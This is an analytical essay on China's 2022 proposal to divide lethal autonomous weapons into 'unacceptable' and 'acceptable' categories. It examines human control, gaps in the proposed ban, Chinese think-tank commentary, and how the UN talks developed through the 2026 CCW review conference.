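The danger of relying on the machine matters most for China's proposal, because a system with a working stop button can meet the requirement of suspension "at any time" even if its operator cannot judge when to press it. If a defence system detects twenty incoming objects and gives its operator five seconds to stop it from firing, the operator will probably let it fire, even if one of the objects is an airliner.

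Existing weapons provide some evidence for this. Bode and colleagues report that operators of air defence systems often have only a short time in which to veto an attack, and that their role has become both minimal and more complex. Drawing on human factors research, they argue that meaningful control requires operators to understand how the system reaches its decisions, know enough about the situation and be able to question the system's output. In their view, air defence operators do not meet these three conditions. China's conditions for acceptable weapons do not explicitly include any of them, although its call for comprehensive training might help with the first.

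Lin makes a similar point about weapons that people only supervise. These weapons can give an illusion of meaningful control, while automation bias (the habit of trusting a machine even against the evidence) leaves the real decision to the software. But people also make mistakes on their own. Lin mentions the American warship *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. The ship's computer had correctly registered that the plane was climbing, but the crew misread the situation and thought it was about to attack, so more human control would not have saved the plane.

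Speed is a problem for every proposal that relies on human control, including the European one, but especially for China's, because its definition of "acceptable" relies so heavily on the ability to suspend a weapon. One remedy would be to limit where and for how long a weapon may operate, so that people make the important decisions before the fighting speeds up. The seven European states proposed such limits. China wanted regulation to vary with the "different scenarios" of use, but left the specific measures to each state.

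### What happens to the weapons in between?

In 2026 Gerald Mako, a researcher at the Cambridge Central Asia Forum, criticised the 2022 paper's line as "remarkably narrow" because a weapon has to show all five characteristics at once to count as unacceptable. Mako thinks this position suits China, which can speak up for humanitarian principles and still develop most of the weapons it wants. China kept the same threshold in its contributions to the GGE through 2025.

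Mako objects on legal grounds that weapons well short of the threshold could still break humanitarian law. They might fail to tell civilians from combatants, misjudge proportionality or take inadequate precautions, especially in cluttered places where they behave unpredictably. Mako says that China is developing many of the technologies the ban would miss, but does not name any. The loitering munitions that Bode and colleagues list are plausible candidates, though reports that they can identify targets do not establish that they attack without permission.

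Mako assumes that any weapon outside the ban is permitted as long as people have "appropriate" involvement, which could mean only supervising it. The 2022 text is stricter. It does not use the word "appropriate" and requires acceptable weapons to be "always under human control", so a munition that no one can call off would not qualify.

The disagreement is over how to classify a weapon that is neither banned nor acceptable. China asked states to sort autonomous weapons "into two categories", which implies that every weapon belongs in one of them. Counting the weapons in between as acceptable would make the conditions for acceptable weapons much less effective, while counting them as unacceptable would make the ban far wider than "all of the five characteristics" suggests. The delegation's answer to Canada in July 2022, that the five features belong together, supports Mako's reading. The phrase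 "not limited to" is weak evidence against it.

States could close the gap by making the conditions for acceptable weapons binding, so that armies could use only weapons that meet them. They could also ban any lethal weapon that operates without human control, whatever its other characteristics. Either change would remove much of the freedom that China's wording preserves.

The gap also affects who answers for mistakes. Under humanitarian law, commanders are supposed to answer for violations, and Mako argues that holding them responsible becomes much harder when a weapon is highly but not fully autonomous. If an officer supervises a dozen munitions and one of them hits an ambulance, the officer can blame the software, and the manufacturer can point out that the officer had a stop button. China's conditions for acceptable weapons do not settle which of them is responsible.

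## How much attention did the proposal get in China, and did it last?

The gap between the two categories left Chinese scholars much to debate, but CISS, the Tsinghua think tank, did not address it. Two reports it published on the governance of autonomous weapons within eight months of the July 2022 session do not mention the "unacceptable" and "acceptable" categories. The categories appeared in a CISS glossary in 2024, but China left them out of several of its statements in 2025.

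### Two camps, with China in neither

In their CISS report of January 2023, Zhu, Qiao-Franco and Su wanted to explain why states disagree so sharply about human control. They individually cite two of their 21 interviews with delegates, both from April 2017, more than five years before the proposal. But they also describe papers that ten developing countries submitted to the talks in July 2022, so they probably knew of China's paper too.

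The three scholars describe two camps. The United States leads a group of developed countries that want voluntary rules. It submitted its first joint paper with Australia, Britain, Canada and Japan in June 2021. In March 2022 the five countries and South Korea proposed a set of "good practices", under which people would supervise a weapon from research to operation and its users would receive training. The scholars say these governments believe that fully autonomous weapons do not exist yet and that better technology will reduce the remaining risks.

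The other camp wants a treaty. Six developing countries, including Costa Rica and the Philippines, formed the group in June 2021 because they were unhappy with the slow progress of the Non-Aligned Movement, the large bloc they had worked through until then. It had thirteen members by December 2022. The group wants to ban states from developing, trading, deploying or using LAWS, and wants clear legal rules to make autonomous weapons predictable, reliable and explainable.

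Zhu, Qiao-Franco and Su give three explanations for the split, one of which is that countries differ in their ability to develop weapons. The United States and its allies have invested in military automation since the 1970s and expect it to speed up their strikes and spare their soldiers. Countries that cannot keep up have more reason to want a treaty that holds the leaders back.

Another explanation is that negotiating takes people and time. Some poor countries send one delegate or an intern to Geneva, or skip discussions altogether, and one official from a developing country said that LAWS were not a priority for many states. A small delegation would struggle to work out how much human control is "appropriate" for each kind of weapon. It can more easily support a complete ban, often with help from campaigners, some of whom advise delegations.

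The third explanation is historical. The United States, Britain and France tested nuclear weapons in the South Pacific, and a Russian general said in 2017 that Russia had tested more than 200 weapons in Syria. The Palestinian delegation feared that rich countries would likewise develop autonomous weapons and test them on other people's territory.

China does not fit this scheme well. It has a large defence industry and can afford specialist negotiators, so by the first two explanations it should have sided with the United States. Yet it asked for a treaty against some autonomous weapons. Its 2022 proposal combined a legal ban on "unacceptable" weapons, which the thirteen wanted, with letting each country set its own rules for "acceptable" ones, which the American group could probably have accepted.

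The seven European states that proposed their own two-tier approach also do not fit into two opposed camps, and the paper leaves them out too. It may therefore have omitted China's categories because it sorts states this way, so the omission is weak evidence that its authors wanted to avoid the subject.

They do list China's 2021 position paper, along with NATO's AI strategy and the Pentagon's plan for "responsible AI", as an example of major powers using soft ethical rules to supervise the technology. The 2022 paper would have fit less well because it also called for a legal instrument.

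CISS is only one think tank, so its reports cannot represent Chinese commentary as a whole. In particular, they are not evidence about the work of the China Institute of International Studies (CIIS), the foreign ministry's own think tank.

### From equipment to conduct

Two of the three authors, Zhu and Su (2023), returned to the subject on 23 March 2023 in *人工智能全球安全治理的发展态势与新动向* ("Trends and new developments in the global security governance of AI"). The paper reviewed a summit on military AI that the Netherlands had hosted in February. More than 2,000 people from 100 countries attended the summit, and over 60 states endorsed its call to action.

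Zhu and Su noticed that officials at the summit talked less about controlling equipment and more about regulating conduct. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said arms control had traditionally focused on capabilities or technology, whereas recent discussions tried to establish which behaviour is responsible. Zhu and Su suggest three possible reasons. Nobody has defined the technology well enough to know which equipment to control. Technologically strong states may want to secure their lead before accepting limits on equipment. And whoever develops the language and technical standards of "responsible AI" first gains influence over the rules.

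Such a shift would affect the two halves of China's proposal differently. An official could in principle apply the ban's five characteristics to a weapon before anyone uses it, whereas a rule on conduct depends on how people use the weapon. For example, the same radar-homing munition may be lawful over the open sea but reckless beside a civilian airport. A conduct rule would therefore cover the many weapons that fall between China's two categories, but violations would often become clear only after an attack.

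China's conditions for acceptable weapons would be easier to keep after the shift because they already partly concern conduct. They require people to keep the weapon under control and use it in line with humanitarian law. China also wanted rules to vary with the scenario.

Zhu and Su distrust conduct rules, at least when Western governments write them, and accuse the United States and Europe of using "soft rules" to gain an advantage and build small circles that exclude China. As evidence, they note that the G7 countries, Australia and India are at the centre of the OECD, the G20 and the Global Partnership on AI, while China and Russia take part only in the G20's AI principles. This shows that China had less influence on such rules, but not that the rules were unfair to it.

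The same suspicion could apply to China's proposal, though Zhu and Su do not consider this. Letting each state regulate its own acceptable weapons would leave a strong military power a lot of freedom.

Zhu and Su did not mention the proposal when they defended China against a Pentagon official, who had complained that neither China nor Russia had publicly explained how it made sure that its military AI worked safely and reliably. They replied that the United States had better technology and more combat experience, so it naturally wrote its policies sooner. They could have added that China had asked for acceptable weapons to be reliable and under human control, but this would have only partly answered the complaint, since the 2022 paper contains no procedures for checking this.

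Public pressure on the subject also seems to have been weaker in China than elsewhere. Zhu and Su cite a 2021 Ipsos survey in which 61 per cent of people across 28 countries opposed LAWS. Opposition was 55 per cent in the United States and 42 per cent in China.

### The categories become reference material

The two categories reappeared on 30 August 2024 in CISS's *人工智能术语研究阶段性成果* ("Interim results of research on AI terminology"), a glossary with 26 entries. Its fourteen compilers included Chen Qi, who in 2023 had argued against a total ban; Li Qiang, who in 2019 had wanted to prohibit "highly lethal AI weapons" altogether; and two professors at the military's National University of Defense Technology.

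The group used national standards or military encyclopedias for several entries, and drew on twenty years of Chinese scholarship to write its own definition of "intelligent weapons". For autonomous weapons, it reproduced the government's text without comment. The glossary therefore shows that specialists treated the 2022 paper as the authoritative Chinese wording, but not whether they agreed with it.

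The Chinese wording in the glossary helps clarify two of the obscure points in the English version. The second characteristic is "full autonomy" (全自主性), which is narrower than plain "autonomy". A weapon meets the evolution criterion if its new abilities go beyond human "prediction" (预测), where the English has "expectations". This makes the criterion a little easier to understand, because the worry is then about a weapon that nobody can predict, whatever its developers hoped for.

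The glossary's wording also suggests a stricter reading of "not limited to": an unacceptable system should "satisfy" the five characteristics but not be limited to them (应满足但不限于). Read literally, this means a weapon must have all five, and possibly others, to count as unacceptable. That would make the ban even narrower than its critics assume, although the drafters may only have meant that the list was unfinished.

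A separate entry deals with meaningful human control, which the group calls a scholarly concept and not an official military term. The group takes it to mean that a person gives the final confirmation at critical points, such as when the system verifies a target, locks on to it and is about to strike. China's condition for acceptable weapons, that people can suspend them at any time, is less demanding, but the group does not comment on the difference. An air defence system that fires unless its operator presses a button might meet China's condition, but it would lack meaningful human control as the group defines it, because nobody confirms the shot.

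### China's statements in 2025 and 2026

China itself mentioned the categories less than one might expect. In 2025 it sent the General Assembly its views on military AI, in response to a resolution from the previous year. The submission cites the 2021 position paper and a general 2023 initiative on AI governance, but not the 2022 paper. Its closest equivalent to the two categories is a call for "classified and graded management" (分类分级管理), which also appeared in the 2021 paper. The omission is not very surprising, because the submission covers all military uses of AI, from logistics to command.

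In October 2025, a Chinese delegate devoted a paragraph to autonomous weapons in a speech to the General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament. According to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Statement by Chinese Delegation at the Thematic Debate on Conventional Weapons* (2025), China supported negotiating a binding instrument "when the conditions are mature", but wanted states to agree first on "working characterisations" of LAWS and on the scope of regulation. The delegate did not offer the five characteristics as a starting point.

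The 2025 statement puts agreement on characterisations and scope first, which makes the treaty sound more distant than it did in 2022. China said then that sorting weapons into two categories would not hinder talks on their definition. Under the 2025 order, a state that dislikes the proposed treaty can delay it by disputing what LAWS are.

A few days later, on 6 November, the committee voted on a resolution that urged states to finish work on the elements of an instrument. Mako reports that 156 states voted for it, the United States and Russia voted against, and China abstained.

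The omission is harder to explain in the working paper that China (2025) submitted to that month's annual CCW meeting. China said it had played a constructive part in the GGE and gave examples of its position papers, one on military applications of AI and one on AI ethics, but did not name the 2022 paper, the one devoted to LAWS. China introduced its examples with "such as", so the list was not meant to be complete, and most of the document concerns landmines and the convention in general. The meeting lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*, so there was no debate in which China could have added anything.

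China most likely still held the proposal's position but felt little need to repeat it. Mako found the threshold unchanged through 2025, and no new working papers or change in rhetoric in early 2026, but does not quote a 2025 statement that lists the five characteristics.

Meng Xiangqing, a Chinese officer and professor at China's National Defence University, described the line differently on 30 May 2026, when he led the military's delegation of scholars at the Shangri-La Dialogue, a security conference in Singapore. He said that humans must make the final decision over weapons and that China opposed developing or using lethal intelligent weapons that humans cannot control, as Guo and Su (2026) reported for the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper. He cited China's position paper on military AI and repeated its support for a binding instrument when conditions are ripe.

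Taken literally, Meng's statement would prohibit far more than the 2022 proposal. It would rule out any lethal weapon that people could not control, even one that did not learn and that chose its targets carefully. Meng also objected to developing such weapons. The 2022 paper does not address development, and China said in 2018 that it did not want to ban it. But a speaker at a conference can be much less exact than a diplomat drafting a treaty, and Meng did not present the statement as a new policy.

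Scholars outside mainland China kept using the 2022 paper. In *Silver Tongued*, a master's thesis at National Chengchi University in Taipei, Ellis (2026) lists it among the sources for a comparison of 15 international and 16 domestic Chinese documents. Ellis concludes that China deliberately adapts its language to the audience, promising regulation abroad while keeping its freedom at home. This could explain differences between diplomatic papers and military newspapers. It explains less well why China left the "unacceptable" and "acceptable" categories out of later papers, which were addressed to much the same foreign diplomats as the 2022 paper.

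### The 2026 review conference

Meanwhile the GGE had moved on to a common text. In 2023 states asked it to formulate elements of an instrument by consensus, and its Dutch chair revised a "rolling text" from session to session. By September 2026 more than 70 states supported the text as a basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The group adopted its final report on 4 September, according to a United Nations transcript of its chair's remarks to a preparatory committee.

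The adopted version was weaker than the drafts. The Chinese news agency Xinhua, citing the *Washington Post*, reported that American and Russian diplomats had cut several safeguards on the last day. One would have required systems to work in a "predictable" and "reliable" way, and another would have required people to review AI-chosen targets before an attack. Reliability is one of China's conditions for an acceptable weapon, but Xinhua did not mention the 2022 proposal.

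The CCW's Seventh Review Conference then met in Geneva from 16 November to decide what to do with the text. It ended early on 21 November with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but no commitment to binding rules, according to an Associated Press report published by ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

The last night of talks nearly produced a mandate with two tiers. According to Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, delegates were considering a proposal at about two in the morning to negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to that phrase and to the word "negotiate", and by half past three both were gone. Løvold works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, but the Associated Press describes the same outcome.

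China's part in this is less clear. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), a summary of reporting by the *Guardian*, lists China among the states that expressed support or willingness for a new protocol. That group covers a wide range of views. It includes European states in general, although the summary elsewhere lists France and Germany among those resisting a binding law. Being willing to have a protocol would be consistent with China's position since 2022, but we can't infer from it which weapons China would now agree to ban.

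States will have to answer that question in the next two years. According to the Russian state agency Sputnik, the conference's president said the coming work would establish which weapons should be prohibited under humanitarian law and which could be regulated. If humanitarian law is the test, the prohibited list should be longer than the one China proposed in 2022. The work proceeds by consensus, so China could block a longer list and Russia could block any list.
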